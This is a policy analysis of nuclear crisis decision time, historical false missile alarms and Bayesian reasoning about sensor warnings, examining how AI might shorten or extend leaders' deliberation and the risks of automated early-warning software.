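*Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* estimates that India's supersonic BrahMos cruise missile reaches Pakistani territory in two to five minutes, while Pakistan's slower cruise missiles need 10 to 15 minutes to reach India. India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistan in 2025, and one hit the Nur Khan air base. The Northeast Herald's *Pakistan had 30-45 seconds to respond* reports that an aide to Pakistan's prime minister later said on television that his country had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile was nuclear. This is a politician's account and not a measurement, but it is physically plausible because a BrahMos covers roughly 30 to 55 km in that time, which is about as far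 as a ground radar can detect a low-flying missile.

Neither country could deliberate during a missile's flight, so it is safer not to try to make the decision in that time. India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that states with such a pledge typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. These states would take longer to launch, which lowers the risk of a hasty mistake.

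In South Asia, the hours and days before anyone fires therefore matter most. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* argues that this period has shrunk dramatically. During the 2019 Balakot crisis, for example, observers tracked and reported Indian aircraft movements in real time, which sped up Pakistan's response. In SIPRI's *South Asia's Nuclear Challenges* (2021), Indian and Pakistani experts worried that AI and hypersonic weapons would shorten reaction times further.

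### What leaders do with time

Leaders need time to check the evidence, find alternatives, hear objections and contact the adversary. Seven minutes allows very little of this. A president could hear the radar result, but would almost certainly have no time to ask for options beyond the prepared plans.

The president would also hear little dissent. Blair says about ten senior advisers and commanders would join the president's call if they got on the line in time, but in exercises and real events they sometimes don't. Those on the call would only listen unless the president asked for their views. Blair's timetable has no step for calling Moscow.

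Chambers and colleagues distinguish two errors that haste makes more likely. A president might order a strike that the facts don't justify, or might fail to order one in time to prevent further attacks. They consider a massive launch in response to a false alarm extremely unlikely. They worry more that, during a war, American leaders would misread the purpose of an adversary's nuclear strike and respond in a way that provoked a larger one. After a limited strike in a regional war, the pressure to respond would build over hours or days without a fixed deadline, so a president would have more time to ask questions.

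The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the standard example of what longer deliberation can do. Kennedy had 13 days. The joint chiefs of staff and others pressed him to bomb the Soviet missile sites, but, as The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* recounts, he chose a naval blockade and private diplomacy. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that the Americans raised many of the most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. Kennedy and Khrushchev both became more cautious as the crisis went on. If Kennedy had needed to decide in the first hour, an air strike would have been much more likely.

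But days of deliberation also created risks. Soviet crews used the time to make their missiles ready to fire, and after that an American commander facing a launch would have had only minutes. A longer crisis also leaves more time in which accidents or the actions of local commanders can make things worse. Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba on the twelfth day, when both leaders were already looking for a way to end the crisis.

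Beyond this case, the evidence that short deadlines damage nuclear decisions is mostly expert judgement. AI Frontiers describes a documented tendency for leaders to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, which hours of argument might otherwise discredit. Chambers and colleagues drew on 33 interviews with current and former officials and other specialists, a workshop, and two table-top exercises in which experts tested ideas for relieving time pressure in a plausible scenario. They acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective. None of this was a controlled experiment comparing the choices of similar groups given the same crisis but different deadlines. It is reasonable to believe that seven minutes is worse than seven hours, but these sources can't show how much worse, or whether extending seven minutes to ten would help at all.

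More time would not correct every error either. Chambers and colleagues list bad assumptions, groupthink and information overload as separate causes of miscalculation, and groupthink can persist even when a group has days to decide.

### How AI could shorten the window

AI mainly threatens to shorten the time leaders have before a launch, since it doesn't make ballistic missiles fly faster. The most direct way it does this is by speeding up conventional war. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every four minutes, with AI helping to track and sort them.

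Nuclear weapons don't need this pace, because most of their targets are large and chosen in advance. The danger is that fast conventional strikes may hit something that matters to nuclear forces. SIPRI gives the example of Ukrainian drones, some AI-enabled, which struck Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Satellites are also exposed. *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that some Chinese experts favour acting against American early-warning satellites in a conventional war, to help Chinese missiles get through to regional targets. The United States might think China was blinding it before a nuclear attack. If conventional war moved faster, leaders would face more such incidents per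 day and have less time to interpret each one.

AI-aided tracking creates a different kind of pressure, because a state that thinks an enemy can find its mobile missiles may feel that it must use them before it loses them. According to CSIS, if North Korea suspected that the United States could track and destroy its mobile missiles, it might treat any American surveillance aircraft as a threat to them, whatever the aircraft's mission, and prepare to use the missiles early.

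The side tracking the other's nuclear forces can also feel hurried. Chambers and colleagues point out that in a conventional war Russia or China might gradually disable the systems that supply American targeting data. As they did, strikes on their nuclear forces would become less feasible, giving American leaders a reason to strike while they still could. The New Republic describes growing American interest in "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes to stop missiles before they take off. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, has called the widespread use of AI to monitor other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising.

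How far these fears are justified depends on the size of the arsenal. An attacker would have to not only find the missiles but destroy nearly all of them at about the same time. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, but thinks smaller ones may become more vulnerable. It names India, Pakistan and North Korea as states that rely on smaller forces.

Fast-moving news can also shorten the time leaders have to deliberate, mostly before launch. Kennedy had days to deliberate in private during the Cuban missile crisis, but a leader today may face demands for a response within the hour. AI can add convincing fakes to the news, and AI Frontiers notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them. After a limited nuclear strike, wavering allies and hostile propaganda could push a president to respond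 sooner than the military situation required. But during a 30-minute missile flight, the public would probably learn too little to influence the decision.

### Hypersonic gliders and the single-digit claim

AI Frontiers also argues that AI-enabled hypersonic weapons cut the decision window from 15–30 minutes to under 10 minutes. It refers to boost-glide weapons, which a rocket carries to very high speed before they glide and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. It says these weapons aren't much faster than intercontinental missiles, but save time by steering around sensors and getting closer before anyone detects them.

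The comparison mixes two measures. The 15–30 minutes include the time needed to verify the attack. For an ordinary missile from Russia, the president already has less than ten minutes to decide, according to Blair, Lewis and the analysts whom the Congressional Research Service cites.

Flight simulations are also evidence against the claim at intercontinental range. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) simulated a glider based on an experimental American vehicle, the HTV-2, and compared it with ballistic missiles launched on the same booster rocket. The glider arrived slightly sooner than a ballistic missile on a normal high arc but later than one on a depressed trajectory. This is because air resistance slows the glider, while a ballistic missile spends most of its flight in space. A glider that starts its glide at 6 km per second loses half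 its speed over 6,000 km. The model gave a maximum glide of 7,630 km, close to an earlier estimate of 7,500 km for the HTV-2.

Satellites would detect the launch as usual, because the glider rides on a large rocket. The glider then becomes hot enough to glow in infrared. Tracy and Wright estimated that America's older warning satellites could follow it for the first 19 minutes of its glide, about three-quarters of its maximum range, and that newer ones could follow it nearly to the end. When the newer satellites lost it, the glider would be so slow that it could travel only about 400 km further.

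American officials have been less confident. The Washington Times (2022) quotes a Congressional Research Service report in which defence officials call existing ground and space sensors insufficient to detect and track hypersonic weapons. The report also says that these weapons are 10 to 20 times harder for geostationary satellites to detect than ballistic missiles. Some of the disagreement probably arises because shooting down a glider requires a precise, continuous track, whereas warning a president requires much less. The rocket's exhaust supplies the first alert in either case.

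Gliders weaken the second check. They fly low, so the Earth's curvature hides them from ground radars until late in the flight, as the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* explains. A radar near the target might detect one only when it is a few hundred kilometres away, about two minutes before impact. In Blair's timetable, the president would have had to decide long before that, using satellite data alone. Because a glider can turn, it is also harder to tell early on whether it is heading for a silo field or for Washington.

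A few gliders would still give a president little reason to launch hundreds of missiles. Russia deploys its nuclear-armed Avangard on SS-19 missiles that can carry six ordinary warheads, but reports suggest that each will carry only one glider, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Attacking 400 silos with gliders would therefore take many more missiles than attacking them with ordinary warheads, though a handful of gliders might be enough to attack a capital. For the United States, then, gliders reduce the quality of the evidence more than the time leaders have. Countries without warning satellites are worse off, because they would lose most of the warning their radars give against ballistic missiles.

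### Can AI buy time?

Some hope that faster analysis will leave leaders more of a missile's flight time to decide. In July 2021 the US Northern Command ran its Global Information Dominance Experiments, which combined sensors around the world with AI and cloud computing. According to CSIS, Northern Command's commander, General Glen VanHerck, said the system could help forecast events and give commanders more time to decide.

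Blair's timetable suggests that software that assessed the data instantly would save at most three minutes after a launch, the time between the first satellite detection and the warning teams' report. That would extend the president's seven minutes to ten. Reaching the president and getting advisers on the line takes another five minutes, which better analysis would not shorten. Radar still could not confirm the detection until the missile rose above its horizon, so the president would spend the extra minutes waiting for that confirmation.

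AI could save far more time before a launch. Chambers and colleagues want better detection of the signs that an adversary is preparing to use nuclear weapons, so that officials can develop options and consult hours or days earlier. They say that the US government's close daily monitoring of Soviet nuclear forces has withered since the Cold War, and AI might restore some of it. Rhombus Power, which sells such software, told Politico that its product had calmed a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases, which looked like nuclear preparations, was harmless. The New Republic reports that one of the company's tools made roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000 were accurate.

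Whether leaders would use the saved time to deliberate depends on what sets the deadline. A missile's flight time is fixed, so any minute that analysts save can go to the president. In a conventional war, each side's deadline depends on how fast the other side acts. If both sides use AI to strike sooner, neither gains any time to think. According to AI Frontiers, the US military aims to complete the cycle of observing, deciding and acting more quickly in non-nuclear war. In Iran, AI helped American forces hit thousands of targets in a few weeks. In a war between nuclear powers, commanders would probably also use the saved time to strike faster, unless they deliberately reserved some of it for deliberation.

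## How can leaders tell a real attack from a false alarm?

A leader who receives a warning needs to know how likely it is that an attack is under way and what each possible response would do. Sensors supply most of the evidence about whether there is an attack. But attacks are so rare that in ordinary times even an alarm from a very good sensor is probably false.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, and the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 days there would be about one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm was real would therefore be only about 1%.

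The same alarm is much more likely to be real in a crisis, when an attack is already more likely. If the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, then 100,000 days would bring 99 detected attacks and about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about half the time. If the daily chance is 1 in 100, the same number of days would bring 990 detected attacks and 99 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about 91% of the time.

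These figures come from Bayes' rule, which combines the probability of an attack before the alarm, called the prior, with the sensor's accuracy:

probability of attack after an alarm = (prior × 0.99) / (prior × 0.99 + (1 − prior) × 0.001)

An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 (0.99 divided by 0.001). The resulting odds depend on what the odds were before the alarm.

Engineers can estimate a sensor's false-alarm rate by running it for long enough. Leaders have to judge the prior probability of an attack from politics, intelligence and news, because no state has ever attacked a nuclear-armed rival with nuclear weapons and so nobody can measure it. Two sensible advisers might put it at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. After the same alarm, the first would conclude that the chance of an attack is 50%, and the second that it is 91%.

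False news can therefore change what a sensor reading means without anyone touching the sensor. If forged reports of mobilisation raise a government's prior estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, an alarm that would have meant a 1% chance of attack now means a 50% chance. This can happen even when the sensor has correctly detected something. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes how the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise on 15 March 1980. One appeared to be heading for the United States, and senior officers met by phone to assess the threat. If fake reports of Soviet war preparations had been circulating that day, the same accurate detection would have looked much more like an attack.

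### What a second sensor adds

If two sensors of this quality both raise an alarm, each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, but only if their errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm in one doesn't make a false alarm in the other more likely. With a prior probability of 1 in 100, the first alarm raises the probability of an attack to 91%, and the second raises it to 99.99%.

Now suppose that half of the first sensor's false alarms also appear on the second, because the same thing triggers both. Two alarms then mean only about a 95% chance of an attack. The second alarm adds little because it would occur half the time even if the first were false.

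| Chance of attack before any alarm | One sensor alarms | Two independent sensors alarm | Two sensors alarm, with half of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 95% |

This is the statistical case for dual phenomenology, the American rule of checking infrared satellites against radars. For a state with secure forces and a launch threshold of 99%, two independent alarms would be enough in the two tenser of the three situations, while two alarms with shared errors would not be enough in any of them.

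A second sensor also helps when it detects nothing. If the probability of an attack is 1 in 100 before any alarm, one alarm raises it to 91%. If an independent sensor that should also have detected the attack shows nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. The lack of a second detection exposed several of the worst false alarms in history, but a leader has to wait until the second sensor could have detected the missiles.

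### More sensitivity, more false alarms

The example also quantifies Schelling's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose engineers make the sensor more sensitive, so that it detects 99.9% of attacks but gives a false alarm in 1 of 100 periods. It now misses a tenth as many attacks. But with a prior of 1 in 100, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack falls from 91% to 50%.

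In their Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this balance "a continuing problem". American satellites compared each heat source with the known signatures of Soviet missiles, and various natural phenomena looked similar. Officers held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. They also held 3,703 routine conferences in those 18 months about other launches, natural events and changes to the sensors. The level above the conferences on possible threats is a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater counted four of these. Nobody had ever convened the final level, which includes the president.

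Besides this filtering by people, the design of the satellites helps a sensitive system avoid constantly alarming the president. Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that American warning satellites look for infrared light at wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so the lower atmosphere blocks most of the sunlight reflected from clouds and the ground. It also hides a missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 km, which shortens the warning by about a minute. The satellites scan the same area every ten seconds, and in that time a missile has usually moved into a different square of the image, while a sunlit cloud has hardly moved.

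A state can also choose to react only to large attacks. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* concluded that the Russian system could probably detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect individual launches. That is a serious weakness if the danger is a single missile aimed at the capital, but it matters less to a state that would launch on warning only against an all-out attack. Such a policy also helps guard against false alarms, because a single spurious detection wouldn't look like an all-out attack.

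### When the computers were wrong: 1979 and 1980

The best-documented American false alarms came from errors in the computers behind the sensors, not in the sensors themselves. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command responsible for missile warning, showed a massive Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

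Forden and colleagues repeat the usual explanation, that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012), this is a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds.

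Raw satellite data showed that the warning was false, since no satellite had detected a launch. NORAD officers later told a senator that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. Less senior people elsewhere, who were looking at the processed display, had much less reason to doubt the warning.

Three more false alarms followed in 1980, all caused by the same faulty communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing circuit began replacing some zeros with twos.

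Defense Secretary Harold Brown described three false alarms to President Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June it showed two missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. That alarm lasted about 32 minutes. NORAD then installed a software check to catch the fault, but the check failed when the fault recurred on 6 June. Crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

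One of these incidents seems to have come close to reaching the president. Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in a night-time call that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was about to phone Carter when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the details better because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the false missile count reached the low thousands.

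Hart and Goldwater list three clues that convinced the command posts on 3 June that the warning was false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Only the first clue depended on having independent sensors. The other two appeared because the fault was random, and a fault that sent the same plausible attack data to every command post would have produced neither.

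The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly and only people could order a response. They were less sure that the crews could have recognised a real attack that began amid the false data. According to the Archive, Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have had much worse consequences if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a period of serious tension. Bayes' rule supports his argument, because tension raises the prior probability of an attack and a test would have given the satellites a real launch to detect.

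NORAD's remedies were simple. It moved software testing to a separate site, changed the format of the test messages, and added a display of what it was sending to others. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. GAO thought these computer failures had been preventable, but that misread launches like the one in March 1980 could happen again because nobody can build a system that covers every exception. False reports were still occurring about four years later, when GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reviewed the repairs.

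### One AI system reading both sensors

The 1980 fault corrupted the displays at several command posts because they all depended on one piece of equipment. An AI system that interprets both satellite and radar data could create the same kind of dependence, but it would be harder to notice. Such systems are attractive because satellite and radar data together can settle cases that neither could settle alone. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine the data this way in American early warning and to reduce false alarms, but they infer this from public documents and have no direct evidence of a working system.

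Suppose the software detects a heat source that looks like a missile in satellite data, and this leads it to classify a faint, ambiguous radar return as a missile too. The leader hears that satellite and radar agree, but the radar has added very little because the software has mostly counted the satellite's evidence twice. A gap in the training data or a faulty update could have the same effect if it made the software misjudge both signals. The sensors would still be physically independent, but the leader would in effect be in the situation shown in the right-hand column of the table above.

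Leaders can also count the political context twice. Suppose the software raises the prior probability of attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 because of a report of mobilisation, then gives a 50% chance of attack. The president has seen the same report. If he assumes that the 50% comes from sensors alone and makes his own upward adjustment of the same size, he will arrive at about 99%. He therefore needs to know what information the software's estimate already includes.

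A combined system would also produce more coherent errors than the broken circuit did. Software designed to turn scattered data into one clear picture would probably show every command post the same picture, with a consistent number of missiles on plausible paths. Leaders want this consistency during a real attack, but in 1980 inconsistency helped officers recognize the false alarm. Officers can keep this check only if they can still see each sensor's data before the software combines it.

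### When the sensors were fooled: 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the centre near Moscow that had to judge whether such warnings were valid, decided that this was a false alarm.

Forden and colleagues think that sunlight caused the false alarm. The satellite viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against space. This angle normally reduced reflections, but close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana briefly lined up, and high clouds may have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The system counted further launches as different clouds caught the light. This explanation is a reconstruction from orbits and geometry, not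 an official finding.

Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which the Soviet Union had only recently started using. The magazine Physics Today reports that ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Bayes' rule supports his first reason. Suppose only 1 attack in 100 would begin with about five missiles, while most false alarms look roughly like that. The reading then multiplies the odds of an attack by about 10 instead of 990. Even with a prior of 1 in 100, the chance of an attack is only about 9%. But this reasoning assumes that any attack would be massive. That was the standard Soviet assumption in 1983, but it would be less safe today, when American planners worry more about a limited nuclear strike than an all-out one.

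*Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2022) argues that Soviet forces were mainly organised to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived, rather than to launch on warning. If so, passing on the false warning would have been dangerous but would probably not have led directly to a launch. Popular accounts often say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, which assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched on warning. A plan to wait for explosions before retaliating protects a state against false warnings, whoever is on duty.

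After 1983 the Soviet Union began keeping another satellite over the eastern Atlantic, where it viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle. Sunlight was unlikely to cause a false alarm in both satellites at once. Two sensors of the same type can therefore have fairly independent errors if they observe from different places. However, shared software can introduce the same errors into the interpretation of data from different types of instrument.

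On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a real rocket that looked like an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. It was a Black Brant XII, which American and Norwegian scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues reconstruct how this happened. The rocket's first two stages fell away too low for the radars to detect. Its burnt-out third stage then trailed behind it at about the same distance as a Trident's discarded first stage, while its fourth stage climbed at about the speed of a Trident's second stage. The rocket also shed its nosecone at a height and speed similar to a Trident's.

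The rocket was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there might have blinded the radars before a larger attack. A warning officer relying on Petrov's rule might have dismissed a real attack that began this way, because a single missile seems an odd way to start a war.

Satellites were decisive in identifying the false alarm because they showed no launches from American missile fields. They couldn't monitor the ocean areas where Trident submarines might have been, which may explain why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

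Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects accounts that differ greatly on how dangerous the launch was. President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces and one of Forden's co-authors, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. He rates the danger at 3 out of 10 because Russia's normal procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching. The evidence that Yeltsin nearly launched is weak, although there is strong technical evidence that the rocket resembled a Trident.

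The alarm could also have been avoided without better sensors. The scientists had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice never reached the radar crews. If the crews had known that a research rocket was due, they would have had much more reason to think the launch was harmless.

It is uncertain whether Russia can make this kind of check today. Headlines in the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* archive described the country's warning satellites as "not in good shape" in December 2025 and, four days later, as ones that "may not be dead yet". If the satellites aren't working, Russian leaders who see another strange radar track may have no independent sensor to check it against.

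### What machine learning could add

Machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, could make alarms more informative. Suppose it cut the sensor's false alarms from 1 in 1,000 periods to 1 in 10,000 and still detected 99% of attacks. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 50% to 91%. In quiet times, with a prior of 1 in 100,000, it would rise from 1% to only 9%, so most alarms would still be false.

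Agahi writes that, besides filtering out false missile tracks, software could compare a heat source with the infrared signatures of past launches and look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. The comparison extends what the American system already did in 1980. The sensor check might have helped the Soviet crew in 1983, but would not by itself have caught the American faults of 1979 and 1980, which arose after the data had left the sensors. The useful check for those faults was an ordinary program that compared the messages NORAD meant to send with the ones it sent.

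Training data is a harder problem. Software can learn what a missile looks like because states have recorded thousands of missile tests and space launches, but there are no recordings of a nuclear attack. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that there is little data from nuclear crises of any kind, and that peacetime data may be a poor guide to them. In a crisis, more aircraft are flying, forces move in unusual ways and an adversary may be jamming sensors. The false-alarm rate that engineers measured in calm conditions may therefore be far below the rate in a crisis, which is the only time anyone is likely to consider a launch.

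Developers can fill the gap by training software on simulated attacks, but a simulation contains only what its designers expect. During the 1979 false alarm, the screens showed a simulated Soviet attack, so software trained on similar simulations would probably have judged it a near-perfect match for a real one.

It also takes a long time to show that a new system is reliable. If the true rate of false alarms were 1 per 1,000 days, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 days, so engineers who want to be 95% confident that a system does better than that need more than eight years without a false alarm. A major change to the software would restart the count. Testing the system on old sensor recordings would be much faster, if a state has kept them. Forden and colleagues reported in 2000 that American satellites sent about half a percent of their raw data to the ground and discarded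 the rest in orbit. Russian satellites sent down almost everything, which gave Russia a detailed record of natural phenomena that could be mistaken for missiles.

Even a large record will not include everything. The 1983 false alarm came from a rare alignment that the satellite's designers had not foreseen, and the 1995 one from a rocket in an unfamiliar configuration. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe automated systems as brittle, meaning they do well in the conditions they were built for and often badly in new ones. People also make mistakes in new situations, but Petrov could consider things outside the sensor data, such as how new the satellites were and how he thought a war would start. Messmer adds that neural networks, the most common type of machine-learning model, reach conclusions in ways people find hard to follow. An officer with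 a few minutes would struggle to find out why the software had classified something as an attack.

An adversary might also try to deceive the software. Horowitz and colleagues explain that carefully altered inputs can make a neural network misidentify something with high confidence, and that tampering with its training data can make it learn the wrong patterns. When they wrote, there was no complete defence against altered inputs. A nuclear warning system would be much harder to deceive than a program on the internet, because an attacker would need to know a lot about a secret system and get false signals into its sensors. It is easier to imagine an adversary using these methods to hide a real attack than to fake one, since few states would want to convince a nuclear-armed rival that it was under attack, though a third party hoping to start a war might.

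Horowitz and colleagues still think that well-designed automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time. That is plausible for narrow tasks whose results people can check, such as filtering out tracks that move too slowly to be missiles, though the filter must also be tested to see whether it rejects real missiles. The case is weaker for software that is meant to determine whether a country is under attack, because nobody can test it on a real attack. Brown told Carter in 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one, and software trained only on false alarms could also dismiss a real attack.

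### Knowing what each response would do

Even a leader who is certain that an attack is real needs to know the likely effects of launching, waiting or raising alert levels. Some of these effects are fairly easy to calculate. According to Saltini and colleagues, software already calculates where and when incoming missiles will land, and command centres have programs that show leaders their options and the consequences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* suggests that AI could help identify the size and targets of an attack. A leader would then know how many of his own missiles would survive if he waited, which often determines whether he has any reason to hurry. But the paper also warns that AI working from wrong information could reach disastrous conclusions.

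Other effects are much less certain, and governments overlooked some for decades. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, notes that scientists recognised the possibility of nuclear winter only about four decades after the first nuclear weapons. Smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight around the world, including over the country that launched the weapons. Even a president who carefully weighed the consequences of a large launch in 1970 would not have considered this effect, which may be the most harmful.

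Tegmark describes a later climate simulation of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, in which 150 million tonnes of smoke reached the upper atmosphere. Summers in the main farming regions of the United States, Russia, Europe and China were about 20°C colder for two years, and still about 10°C colder a decade later. Most food production would fail. The result depends heavily on how much smoke there is and how high it rises, and both are uncertain. Faster computers can improve the climate model, but they can't supply good data on how modern cities burn in a nuclear war. A decision aid that showed only one figure for expected deaths would hide this uncertainty from a leader who had no time to ask about it.

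Smaller responses can have unexpected effects too. Hart and Goldwater considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines during the false alarms of 1980, because the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape. But journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already complained to Carter that the 1979 false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

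On 3 June 1980, an attempt to end a false alarm led to military preparations. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedures, the conference prompted the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

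## Does more data give leaders a better picture?

Situational awareness is an accurate overall picture of what is happening, and gathering data is only the first step toward it. In 1995 Mica Endsley, an American engineer who had studied fighter pilots, published a model that divides situational awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what is likely to happen next.

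In a nuclear crisis, leaders need all three levels for both sides' forces, and can easily neglect their own side's. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, an American officer could have been certain that no missiles were coming without knowing that the Pacific Command's airborne command post had taken off, or how that would look to Soviet officers. The table gives an invented example.

| Level | The adversary's forces | One's own forces, as the adversary may see them |
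|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Twelve mobile launchers have left their garrison | Crews are loading six bombers in view of the adversary's satellites |
| Understanding | The launchers may be exercising, hiding from an attack or preparing to fire | A precaution may look like preparation for a strike |
| Projecting | If nothing else changes, the launchers will probably return within days | If the bombers take off, the adversary may send out more launchers |

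More sensors mainly help with perceiving. They can count the launchers faster and more accurately, but they can't show why the launchers left.

### Why better sensing looked safe

For most of the nuclear age, experts assumed that having more information about an adversary made war less likely. According to CSIS's *When is More Actually Less?*, they reasoned that early and accurate warning reduces miscalculation, gives leaders more time to decide and makes them less afraid of losing their weapons to a surprise attack. Older sensors also watched the adversary from outside its territory, so they seldom alarmed it.

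CSIS's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2020), a two-year study by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, questioned whether this still holds. Newer tools include long-endurance drones, underwater vehicles that follow submarines, and cyber intrusions, and many of these tools operate close to or inside the adversary's territory. The researchers ran eight table-top exercises with nearly 150 people, from young scholars to senior experts. One scenario began with a naval incident between China and Taiwan, and another with North Korea seizing a South Korean island. Participants often worried more about provoking the adversary with an intrusive sensor than about losing the information it would provide. The exercises show that such people recognise the danger when discussing a scenario, but they don't show how a real adversary would react.

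The study describes three routes from better sensing to escalation, which it calls provocation, entanglement and information complexity.

Surveillance can provoke a country that mistakes it for an attack or for preparation for one. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, saying it had entered Iranian airspace, which American officials disputed. The United States reportedly planned strikes on Iranian military sites in response, and the president called them off at the last minute. Because a drone carries no pilot, its owner may be more willing to send it somewhere dangerous, and the other side may be more willing to shoot it down. Cyber spying is even harder to interpret, because an intruder who enters a network to copy files can sometimes also install software that damages the network.

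Surveillance can also tempt a country to strike first. A government might start tracking an adversary's mobile missiles to protect itself, find that it knows where nearly all of them are, and decide to destroy them while it can.

Entanglement means that conventional and nuclear forces depend on the same equipment. Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites were used only to detect nuclear missile launches. Their successors also direct missile defences and gather technical intelligence. The United States has never had communications satellites that served its nuclear forces alone, so jamming them to win a conventional battle could look like preparation for a nuclear attack. Defensive equipment can also seem threatening. The United States has placed THAAD anti-missile batteries in South Korea to intercept North Korean missiles, but Chinese officials fear that the radar could also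 observe China's missile tests and so weaken China's deterrent.

Information complexity is the difficulty of finding, managing and interpreting large amounts of data. Hersman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people carried out simulated command tasks with varying amounts of information. More relevant information did not improve their performance, and it left them feeling less aware of the situation and less trusting of their team-mates. Hersman and colleagues warn that overloaded leaders may rely on what they already believe, or fail to decide.

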